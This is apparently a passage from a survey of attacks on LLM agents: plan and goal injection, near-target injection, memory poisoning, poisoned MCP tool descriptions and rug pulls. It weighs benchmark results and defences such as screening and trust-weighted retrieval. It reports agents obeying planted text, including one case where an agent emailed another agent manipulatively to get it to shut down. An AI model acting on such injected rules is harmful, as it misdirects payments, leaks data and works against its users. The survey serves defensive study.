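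The attacker in this study needs much more access than Mallory's email gives her. The researchers assumed the attacker could edit the stored plan directly, for example through a compromised browser extension or an outside service that stores the agent's context. They also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers put tags around web content to mark it as data and added safety rules to the agent's instructions. These defences sharply reduced ordinary injection attacks through web pages, but a single injection into the plan, with the linking step, still succeeded 46 per cent of the time against Agent-E and 63 per cent against Browser-use, a simpler agent without a separate planner. This may be because a tag can mark a web page as outside text, but an altered plan comes back to the model as its own earlier notes.

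### From the planner to other agents

In larger systems, several agents share the work, and a changed goal can pass from one to the next. Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, studied a pipeline of three. The Planner turns the user's goal g and the context x into a plan π. The Executor carries out the plan and produces outputs o. The Critic compares the result with the goal and labels it aligned, drifted or unsafe:

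π = Planner(g, x)  o = Executor(π)  verdict = Critic(g, π, o)

The attacker's text goes into x. The Executor never receives the goal g, so it cannot tell a planted sub-task from a genuine one. If the Planner's list includes the step "transfer 400 euros to this account", the Executor makes the transfer. One planted text can therefore alter every later step, while an attack on a single tool call may alter only one. Besides the Planner, only the Critic receives the goal and could notice a mismatch.

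Wang tried four attacks on the Planner, each disguised as a tool output or a retrieved document. One replaced the goal, another put a compulsory new step before the other steps, a third supplied false facts, and the fourth gave the Planner a false role with its own rules. The tests covered nine models and 3,479 runs on simulated tasks in finance, medicine, coding and travel. In each run, the same model was used for all three parts.

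GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 68 per cent, but this doesn't support Wang's conclusion that greater capability makes a model more vulnerable. An attack counted as a success when the pipeline's own Critic labelled the result drifted or unsafe. The rate therefore measures how often the Critic flagged a problem, rightly or wrongly, and a more vigilant Critic raises it. GPT-5's Critic also flagged 52 per cent of the travel plans that nobody had attacked.

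With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, the Critic approved nearly every attacked plan, though these plans differed considerably from those the same models made without an attack. Two models acting as outside judges rated how well the plans served the user's goal. Plans made without an attack scored 1.0, while attacked plans that the Critic had approved scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. So in at least some runs, a changed goal passed through the whole pipeline with the Critic's approval.

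Wang attributes this to the shared model, since whatever misled the Planner also misleads a Critic with the same weights. But one of the two judges was Llama-3.3-70B itself, and it too gave low marks to plans that the Llama Critic had approved. The same model can evidently detect the problem when prompted differently, so the Critic's instructions may matter as much as its model.

One model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared immune because its plans didn't change under any attack. But its plans didn't vary in the unattacked runs either, while those of every other model did, so the result may reflect how the test recorded the plans rather than resistance to the attacks. *PlanFlip* gives a clear account of how a false goal spreads, but its rates are a poor guide to which models are safe.

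### Attacks that stay close to the task

Patlan and colleagues found that related steps worked better than unrelated ones. An attacker can take this further and ask for an outcome that is almost the one the user wanted. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call this near-target prompt injection. If y is a correct outcome, a near target is any outcome that lies within some small distance ε of y and is also wrong or harmful:

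near targets = {outcomes within ε of y} ∩ {wrong or harmful outcomes}

One of their examples comes from the banking tasks in AgentDojo. A user asks for a recurring payment to an account, and the correct call schedules a payment of 50 for 1 April. AgentDojo's own attack has the agent change the user's password. One near-target attack keeps the payee and amount but moves the date to 2 April, and another keeps the payee and date but raises the amount to 51. Both are data-flow changes that leave most of the user's task intact.

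To build the benchmark, the researchers gave a language model the correct outcome and asked it for altered versions and instructions that might induce them. They didn't calculate ε and relied on the model to keep the altered versions close to the correct outcome. Automated checks then tested whether the altered outcomes were wrong or harmful, and people audited a sample. The evaluation used seven models, most of them current, and allowed three attempts at each point where an agent would read injected text. The table gives the share of those points in AgentDojo at which at least one attempt succeeded.

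| Model | AgentDojo's original goals | Near target, wrong | Near target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

Developers trained Meta-SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection. On tasks without tools, such as answering questions about a document, the ordinary attacks succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time, and requests for a wrong answer succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time. The training seems to have taught the model to reject instructions that obviously don't belong, rather than all instructions from the wrong source.

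The table overstates the danger somewhat, because the columns use different tests. When the near target is a tool call, the attack counts as a success once the agent makes the call with the attacker's main arguments, whereas AgentDojo's original goals require an actual change in the simulated world. The model that wrote the near-target attacks could also see the correct outcome, which a real attacker might have to guess. The researchers switched reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek and set it to low for the other models with such a setting, so the same models might resist better in normal use.

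An attacker may also gain nothing from a small change. Moving Alice's payment by a day does nothing for Mallory. If she wants 400 euros in her own account, there may be no way to get it that stays close to the user's request. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that near targets help an attacker whose goal is fixed in advance. Their results do show that a low score against unrelated goals is weak evidence about altered dates and amounts. The column of harmful outcomes is a better guide to what a thief could achieve, and the increase there is much smaller.

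### Priorities that shift

When an agent's priorities shift, no single step is clearly wrong. The clearest attempt to cause such a shift deliberately is the objective-drifting attack in *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. The agent shops in a simulated online store, under instructions to keep costs down. The attacker can't change those instructions or message the agent, but can add text to product descriptions and search results. GPT-5.1 planned each attack, and an open model with its safety training removed wrote the text. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the attack had redirected the agent's objective.

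In one example, the user wants a quick-drying T-shirt in a particular size and colour for under $70. In the clean store, the agent buys one for $13.71, the lowest price it has seen. In the altered store, where the text repeatedly praises premium quality, the agent sees the same prices but pays $49.99 for a "Pro" version. That shirt is the right size and within the budget, so checking those requirements would not reveal that the agent had disregarded the instruction to save money.

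The attack succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time against Qwen-3, 79.2 per cent against GPT-4o and 73.7 per cent against GPT-5.1. It succeeded only 15.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both mostly followed their instructions. Newer models have since replaced these, but the wide spread shows that drift isn't an unavoidable result of reading persuasive text.

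It is less certain that the agents drifted gradually. Besides sales talk, the attacker's text could include fake clarifications from the user, false claims about company purchasing policy, and direct attempts to cancel the instruction to save money. A single sentence of that kind might be enough to change the agent's goal. The benchmark's test of defences also casts doubt on gradual drift. A small classifier that looks for malicious instructions in tool results cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5.1 from 73.7 to 7.8 per cent. It should have found much less to remove if the attack had consisted only of harmless-looking praise for better shirts.

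Agents can also drift from their goals with no attacker present. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives in their surroundings. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. As the context got longer, models became more likely to continue patterns already in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

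The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Arike and colleagues measured how far agents strayed over a long run, while Jiang and colleagues counted successful attacks. Together they make it harder to diagnose why an agent's plan has changed. If an assistant that should be saving money starts paying for express transfers, Mallory may have planted text, or the assistant may have picked up the habit from handling fifty urgent invoices. To tell which, an investigator would have to run the same agent again without the suspect text, much as Jiang and colleagues did with their clean store. This works only if the investigator can find all of the text, including anything the agent saved to memory in earlier sessions.

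### False evidence

Agents that maintain computer systems show how much an attacker can do without changing the goal. Such an agent reads the logs and measurements that software produces as it runs, works out what has gone wrong and applies a fix. An outsider usually can't edit the logs, but anyone can send a website a faulty request, and the site may copy part of that request into its error log. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini and colleagues (2025) used such requests to plant plausible but false explanations of errors, which led agents to damage the systems they maintained. The paper appeared in August 2025, so the models it tested are now more than a year old, and current models may be harder to fool.

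An agent in this position is still trying to restore the service. Like the assistant with the forged invoice, it may be correctly treating the tool's output as information. Training it never to obey commands in tool results would help only if the attacker had written a command.

Wang's tests suggest that false evidence is also harder for a second agent to spot. GPT-5's Critic flagged 90 per cent of the plans when the attacker had replaced the goal, but only 40 per cent when the attacker had supplied false facts, even though the plans had changed about as much in both cases. A Critic that compares each step with the goal will find that every step makes sense given the false facts. To catch the error, it would need a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the account number from the user's last payment to Alice.

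## How does a poisoned memory carry an attacker's goal into later sessions?

An assistant that remembers the account number from Alice's last payment can catch a forged invoice, as long as Mallory hasn't influenced that memory. Mallory normally can't open the memory store, but she can send an email. If the assistant saves a note based on that email, it can retrieve the note weeks later, when the email is no longer in the context. Researchers call it memory poisoning when an outsider causes an agent to store content that it will retrieve in later sessions.

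### How an email turns into a preference

An agent's memory system writes entries to a store during or after a session. It may later consolidate the store by merging, shortening or linking entries. When a new session begins, it retrieves some entries and adds them to the agent's context.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that products write memories. The model itself can call a memory tool, as in ChatGPT, or a separate memory manager such as Mem0 can read the conversation and select what to keep. Products also retrieve memories differently. Some assistants load every memory into the context, while others load only the entries closest in meaning to the new request or use a second model to select them.

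A memory entry can omit where its claim came from. Suppose Mallory's email claims that the user wants designers paid through a certain account. The assistant might then save the note "User prefers to pay designers through account X". In the next session, that note appears among the user's real preferences and is worded like them, so the model can treat a claim that arrived as tool output as the user's own wish.

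A poisoned memory can return with the operator's authority if it is loaded as part of the agent's system instructions. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, an October 2025 article from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this on Amazon Bedrock Agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the user's goals and the agent's actions. Later sessions load that summary into the system instructions, and developers can keep summaries for up to a year. The researchers built a travel assistant and had a user ask it to read a web page containing hidden text aimed at the summarising model. The assistant's answer looked normal because the hidden text was unrelated to the user's question. In later sessions, the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server.

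Unit 42 ran its demonstration with Amazon's optional Guardrails filter off. Amazon replied that the filter's prompt-attack policy provides effective protection. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen when an ordinary memory pipeline processes hostile text, but not whether the attack would work against a fully protected deployment.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

For the attack to work, the system has to write the false memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The probability of success in one later session is

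P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the three rates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, Mallory succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44.

That figure is for a single session, but a stored entry can affect many. Suppose there are five later sessions, and the agent has an independent 0.49 chance in each of retrieving the stored entry and acting on it. With a 0.9 probability that the system stored the entry, the probability that the agent follows Mallory's goal in at least one session is 0.9 × (1 − 0.51⁵), or about 0.87. Real sessions aren't independent, since a memory about designers' invoices will come up often when the user pays designers and hardly ever when the user wants a recipe. Still, preventing the write is valuable because, over many sessions, the total probability approaches 0.9 even if the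 rates of retrieval and action are modest.

Attackers have needed less and less access to meet the first condition. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could place entries directly in the agent's store. MINJA (2025) dropped that assumption and used ordinary queries to get an agent to store malicious reasoning. In the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, the attacker never talks to the agent and controls only a document that the user asks the agent to process.

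### How often assistants store a planted memory

To measure the write step, Pulipaka and colleagues paired 700 documents with false memories. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases, the false memory was a preference, belief or similar claim about the user. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as a rule about where to upload the user's files. The researchers used a single template for all the false memories. One model drafted the template and revised it in response to another model's criticism. The researchers counted a write as successful only if a judging model found that the stored note kept the attacker's meaning.

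For the later steps, the researchers put false memories among harmless ones and started a new session without the document. Half of the new requests were about the same subject as the false memory. Requests that called for action ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

The storage rates in the table below are for assistants that write memories with their own tool. The last column covers requests for action on a related subject.

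| Model | False preference or belief stored | False memory about actions stored | Memory about actions acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

According to the paper's results, the range in the last column, 60 to 89 per cent, is the rate at which assistants acted on memories they had already retrieved. The paper's introduction describes it as the retrieval rate, but retrieval was higher, at 94 to 98 per cent for the same requests.

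A separate memory manager stored fewer of the false memories. With it, GPT-5.5's storage rate for false memories about actions fell from 91.5 to 46.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when it ran with the document format and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unusually unlikely to store a false memory about actions. It often refused openly, while other models that didn't store the memory usually ignored the attempt. It stayed fairly resistant even in more permissive setups, so its training probably accounts for some of the difference. But once such a memory was in its context, Sonnet acted on it 60 per cent of the time. Sonnet is protected mainly by not storing these memories, so a user who imported memories from a less careful assistant would lose that protection.

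The researchers also calculated end-to-end success rates, which varied by model. For related requests, 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of attempts to change an assistant's conversational behaviour succeeded. For actions, the range was 3.0 to 66.0 per cent. The top of that range is lower than the roughly 79 per cent obtained by multiplying GPT-5.4's separate rates for actions in the table (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83). One possible reason is that the researchers tested the later steps on a fixed set of goals, whether or not the model had stored each one in the earlier test. Multiplying separately measured rates gives only a rough estimate of how often the whole attack succeeds.

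The attack succeeded much less often on unrelated requests, with end-to-end rates of at most 5 per cent. A false memory about designers' payments is dangerous mainly when the user asks the agent to pay a designer. The memory then looks like useful background, and the agent can follow it while appearing to do what the user asked.

### What the memory system does with the entry

An agent keeps working after an attack, and it can rewrite its memory in each later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked a false memory entry through such sessions. It joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 trajectories, each a series of sessions that share one memory. Of these, 93 stay in one domain, such as banking, and 31 mix four domains. The other 31 also mix domains, but start with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation already in memory. The attacker's only action in each run was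 to add text to one tool result, usually in the first session.

The benchmark separates two ways the attacker's text can resurface. Persistence means the system retrieves an entry from the original write. Propagation means it retrieves an entry that the agent wrote in a later session by copying or reworking the attacker's text. For example, an assistant that pays Mallory because of a false preference may record the payment, and the record then looks like a precedent.

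Two further measures describe what the agent does:

behavioural reach = runs in which at least one later session achieves the attacker's objective ÷ all runs

task-level reach = later sessions that achieve the attacker's objective ÷ all later sessions

Both leave out the session in which the agent first read the text, so any effect must have come through memory. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the single-domain trajectories. All columns but the last use a plain version of the attacker's text. The last column uses a version that another model refined against each memory system.

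| System | What it mainly stores | Written | Retrieved in later sessions | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach | Behavioural reach, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | A hierarchy with a core memory | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
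| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the systems stored the plain text almost every time, so the differences among them arose later. A-MEM searches whole session notes, which still contain the attacker's words. Graphiti also stores the session but returns only facts about relations. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti held an exact copy of the attacker's text but never returned it. Mem0 may have dropped some of the text when it reduced the session to facts.

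The agent didn't always follow the poisoned text it retrieved. With the plain text, it achieved the attacker's objective in roughly a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it, but in 14 per cent with Mem0. Refining the text raised Letta's rate from 24 to 64 per cent.

With refined text, the agent using Graphiti achieved the attacker's objective in the poisoned session only 4.3 per cent of the time, but did so at some later point in 30.1 per cent of runs. A test confined to one session would have missed much of this effect. Copies of the poisoned entry also built up in memory. In A-MEM, the share of poisoned retrievals that included a later copy was about 40 per cent with the plain text and 63 per cent with the refined text. Anyone clearing a compromised agent's memory would have to find those copies as well as the original entry.

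A fuller memory weakened the attack because more entries competed for retrieval. In trajectories that began with about 48 harmless conversations, behavioural reach was zero for Letta but still 45.2 per cent for Memora. The attacker's objective was achieved in only 5.3 per cent of Memora's later sessions. These runs compare complete systems that also differ in how much text they return, so the results can't isolate the effect of any single design choice.

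### Stored preferences that change the plan

A false memory can change which tools an agent calls and in what order. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a memory control-flow attack. The stored entry is a rule about actions, such as always using a particular tool. Mallory might plant a false preference for using her own payment service, or for checking new account numbers after a transfer instead of before.

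The researchers took 36 tools from each of two popular agent frameworks and gave each tool a safe and a risky version. They got the agents to store a preference, cleared the conversation, and gave them an ordinary task. With the malicious preference in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in 97.2 to 100 per cent of tests and broke a required order of steps in 52.8 to 69.4 per cent. The agents did neither when they had no stored preference or a harmless one.

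These figures come from 2025 models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the setup favoured the attacker because the default system prompt told the agent to put stored preferences above its default guidelines. Removing that instruction made little difference, and the attack still succeeded at least 94.4 per cent of the time. Labelling the risky tool as harmful also made little difference. Even after the user corrected the agent, it went back to the risky tool on later tasks.

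The agent's more serious failure is storing an outsider's rule as the user's, not acting on it later. If the user had really asked for that payment service, the agent should have followed the note. When Xu and colleagues had a model summarise each session before saving it, the malicious rule stayed in the summary only 61 to 64 per cent of the time, but the agent followed it in every test where it did.

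Some agents also save skills, which are reusable procedures for kinds of task. A poisoned skill can supply a whole plan instead of one preference. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a benchmark of 1,896 cases, comparing attacks through skills, memory and retained conversation history. Skills were the most vulnerable overall. Models that rarely obeyed hostile text within one request could still be vulnerable when the same kind of text took effect in a later request.

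### A memory that an outsider can keep editing

The memory entry need not contain the attacker's goal. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, Discord access and file systems. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which keeps memory and operating instructions in text files. OpenClaw loads the instruction files on every turn, and the agent can edit them itself.

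One agent, Ash, ran on the Kimi K2.5 model. A researcher who wasn't its owner proposed that the two of them write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could keep editing it.

The researcher then added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in particular ways. One was a security test day, when Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being told to.

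This case involved one agent, and the researcher had to prompt it to consult the document, so the case does not show how often such an attack would work. But it does show that a defence that inspects memories only when the agent writes them can miss this kind of attack, because the harmful rules did not exist yet when Ash saved the link. A later check of the memory file would have found the same harmless-looking link. To catch the change, the software would have to treat the linked document as untrusted content every time the agent opened it.

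### Reports from deployed products

Pulipaka and colleagues reproduced memory poisoning in three live web assistants, trying 25 attacks on each. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 24 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 and Kimi K2.6 in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so the counts show that these attacks carry over to the real interfaces, but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. For Claude, that rate is evidently much lower than these counts suggest.

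*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack similar to Alice's invoice. It targeted the shared memory of ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. The attacker sent the agent a Discord message that ended in a normal question. The agent answered the question, but its software saved the entire message. Later, a different user asked the agent on X to send some cryptocurrency. The agent retrieved the saved message and sent the money to the attacker's address. The researchers had already marked outside content on X as untrusted data, which stopped a simpler attack through replies. The marking didn't stop this attack, because the text came from the agent's own history.

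These are researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show how many people have been victims. Yang and colleagues also cite industry threat reports, including a February 2026 Microsoft report on manipulating AI memory for profit. Such reports suggest that the risk extends beyond laboratories, but they don't establish how many stored memories are false.

### Do screening, labels and expiry help?

The obvious time to stop a false memory is when it is being saved. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this in August on Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers lie in a long chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. One exchange stated that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the user actually had 20. These 360 false memories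 made up about 1.2 per cent of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85.0 to 30.0 per cent.

Aegis screens each memory write for signs of attack. The same screening caught 83.2 per cent of injections on a standard test set, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that no screen that checks only the text could do much better, since a false memory such as "15 playlists" contains no instruction and nothing suspicious. To reject it, the screen would need access to the correct number. The argument is convincing for false facts, but a memory that tells the agent what to do contains an instruction that a screen might detect.

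Even then, the protection varies by model. When Pulipaka and colleagues added optimised warnings to the assistants' instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false preferences or beliefs, even when the attacker adapted the text to the defence. Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2 per cent of them before the attacker adapted and 64.6 per cent afterwards.

Another remedy is to label each memory with the channel it came from and to favour trusted channels in retrieval. Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum:

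score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the request. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. With the other terms equal, an outside entry ranks above a user's entry if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. At the product's default weights for trust (w_t = 0.15) and similarity (w_s = 0.60), that margin is 0.175. The false memories were worded like the questions and gained 0.32 in similarity, so the trust labels made no measurable difference.

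Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and the share of correct answers rose from 30.0 to 47.5 per cent. Karunanidhi then tried the same weights in a store with no false memories, where the true answers had come through an untrusted channel. Correct answers fell from 85.8 to 4.2 per cent because the system no longer retrieved any of the evidence. An assistant with these settings might never recall a genuine email from Alice about her new bank account.

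Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, though the study tried only two. A margin of 0.35, for example, would stop these particular falsehoods. But it would also rank a genuine email below any user memory within 0.35 of it in similarity, and an attacker who refined the wording might still get past it. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota, which would still admit untrusted entries but limit how much of the retrieved context they could fill. Nobody has yet tested the quota in Aegis.

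Any such ranking also depends on correct labels. Karunanidhi cites an argument by the researcher Yedidel Louck that an attacker can disguise a memory's origin through the agent's summaries. If the assistant summarises Mallory's email and the system labels the summary as the agent's work, the system treats Mallory's claim as coming from a more trusted channel. Louck proposes recording the origin when the memory is first written and keeping that record unchanged through every later rewrite.

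Correct labels aren't enough either, because the model has to follow them. Xu and colleagues stored the operator's rules separately from the user's preferences and told the agent that the rules always take precedence. The attack on tool choice succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time in three of six combinations of model and framework, but between 58.3 and 100 per cent of the time in the other three. Some of these successes came when the agent had both the rule and the conflicting preference in its context.

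Expiry, or deleting old memories after a set period, is harder to judge because Karunanidhi did not test it. In Yang and colleagues' mixed-domain runs, the effect of the attacker's text faded over later sessions in four of the five systems without any deletion. In Letta it stayed at about 15 per cent of sessions more than 30 sessions after the attack, so a time limit might help most there. But propagation would weaken a simple limit, because if the assistant copies Mallory's rule into a new note before the old one expires, the copy gets a new date. The limit would have to run from the day the email arrived, which the system can enforce only if it still has a record that the rule came from an email.

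## How can a compromised tool redirect an agent?

A tool's description is usually in the assistant's context before the user types anything, so if Mallory supplies one of the tools, she can put text in front of the model in every session. Her email reaches the context only if the assistant opens it, and a false memory only if the memory system retrieves it.

### What an agent knows about a tool

The model sees a tool's name (such as "transfer"), a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema listing the arguments it accepts (such as a recipient and an amount). After a call, it also sees the result. It normally doesn't see the tool's code.

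Many agents get this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. It works like this:

1. The user or operator adds a server, the program that provides the tools, to the agent's configuration.
2. The agent's software asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and schemas.
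3. The software copies the list into the context. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, describe it as going into the system prompt, before the user's request.
4. The user makes a request and the agent loop starts, with the server running each tool that the model calls.

In the notation used earlier, the context at the start of a task is

C(0) = operator's rules + tool descriptions + user's request

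and the descriptions stay there at every later step. MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a description. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, read the code of eleven popular frameworks for building agents and found that all of them pass the description to the model without checking it.

A poisoned tool description can shape the agent's first plan, while a poisoned result can only change a plan already under way. The description also appears alongside the operator's rules, so the model may give it similar authority. Genuine descriptions have to contain some instructions, such as which date format to use, so a developer can't just train the model to ignore all instructions in them.

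But putting an attack in a tool's description isn't enough to make it work. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved attack texts written for tool results into descriptions. The moved texts succeeded against Qwen3-8B at most 0.1 per cent of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time with the model's reasoning on and 14 per cent with it off. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command in a result stands out because it is the newest text in the context. The same command in a description is one line among many, and nothing in it indicates when it applies. A description gives Mallory more reach than a result does, but she has to write the command as a standing rule.

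### Instructions hidden in a description

Suppose Mallory publishes a currency converter, and the user connected it to the assistant months ago. Its description explains how to convert currencies, and then adds a false rule that payments to suppliers must go through a certain account, which is hers. The user asks the assistant to pay Alice's invoice. The invoice is in euros, so the assistant never calls the converter, but it has read the rule:

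search_mail("Alice invoice") → open(invoice) → transfer(Mallory's account, 400) → report("paid")

The bank's own transfer tool moves the money and works correctly, but the assistant gives it the wrong argument because the assistant is following Mallory's rule. If the converter's record shows no calls, an investigator may not think to examine the converter.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this kind of attack on Claude Desktop and the coding tool Cursor in April 2025. *MCPTox* later tested it with 1,348 cases built on 45 real MCP servers. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, and 72.8 per cent against the most vulnerable model, o1-mini. Changing an argument, as in Alice's case, worked more often (46.7 per cent) than getting the agent to make a different call (26.7 or 36.7 per cent, depending on the trigger). Those models are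 now old, and the benchmark scored the calls they wrote but did not run them.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the calls. In July 2026 they tested 18 models in 12 setups, eleven frameworks and a direct connection to the model, on 45 attack scenarios. Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. An attack counted as a success if the agent made a call that served the attacker, such as one aimed at the attacker's address, or if a request reached that address. The overall success rate was 22.9 per cent, but it varied enormously by model:

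| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the attack was in a tool description. The others used schemas, results and other channels. Overall, tool poisoning through descriptions succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time.

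The planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in only 255 of the 2,113 successes, or about 3 per cent of all scored attempts. This is a lower bound, because in about half of the successes the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call without sending anything. The 22.9 per cent figure is therefore a fair measure of how often the agents acted as the attacker intended, but not of how often they lost data.

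The low rates at the top of the table are encouraging, but the scenarios came from published attacks and were the same for every model, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. Dai and colleagues instead refined their descriptions using an agent's responses, and got the agent to use the attacker's arguments in an average of 95.3 per cent of cases on one public benchmark. None of the detectors they tried reduced that rate. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the gap suggests that a fixed set of attacks can make an agent look safer than it is.

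Recognising the attack didn't always prevent it from working. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still made the tool call the attacker wanted, much as Qwen3-8B did in the work on hidden states.

### A description written to win the choice

Mallory may only need the agent to pick her tool. An agent with hundreds of tools often chooses in two steps. A search program first finds the k tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request, and the model then picks one of them. A malicious tool has to survive both steps:

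P(chosen) = P(among the k found) × P(picked | among the k found)

In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wrote tool descriptions designed to make an agent's search program find their tool and its model pick it. They had no access to the target's tool library, search program or model. On MetaTool, a test set of tool choices, the search step found their tool every time, and GPT-4o picked it 96.4 per cent of the time.

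The results for newer models are less uniform. Persuasive tool descriptions evidently still work on them, but not reliably. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers tools that web pages offer to visiting agents. Five of its test conditions relied on how the attacker framed a tool's description. Averaged over four tasks in each condition, GPT-5.4 called the malicious tool between 0 and 78 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash between 0 and 72 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 0 and 50 per cent. Opus never called it in three of the five conditions.

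If the assistant picks Mallory's payment service because it sounds like the best way to pay Alice, its objective is still to pay Alice. It has been misled, as a person might be by an advertisement. If the tool's code then sends the money to Mallory, the tool does the harm, even though the assistant's plan was sound. If the tool instead returns a result that sends the assistant off on another task, the assistant's objective may change at that point. The selection rate therefore measures how often Mallory gains access to the agent, not how often Mallory takes it over.

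### A trusted tool that changes later

*ChainWatch* (2026) points out that an MCP server can change a tool's definition after a user has checked and approved it, and that the protocol gives the agent's software no built-in way to detect the change. Security researchers call such a change a rug pull.

Suppose the user approves a legitimate invoicing tool in March, and Mallory takes over its supplier in June. She can then use the tool's next update to redirect the agent in two ways.

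Mallory can change the tool's description to include her false rule about supplier accounts. The assistant reads the new text and writes transfer(Mallory's account, 400). For the model, this is the same attack as the poisoned converter, and it changes the objective in the same way.

An attacker can also change only the tool's code, so that the assistant correctly writes transfer(Alice's account, 400) but the tool sends the money to the attacker. The assistant's objective stays the same, as it does whenever a tool's code does the harm by itself, so no examination of the assistant's context or hidden states would reveal the theft before the money moved.

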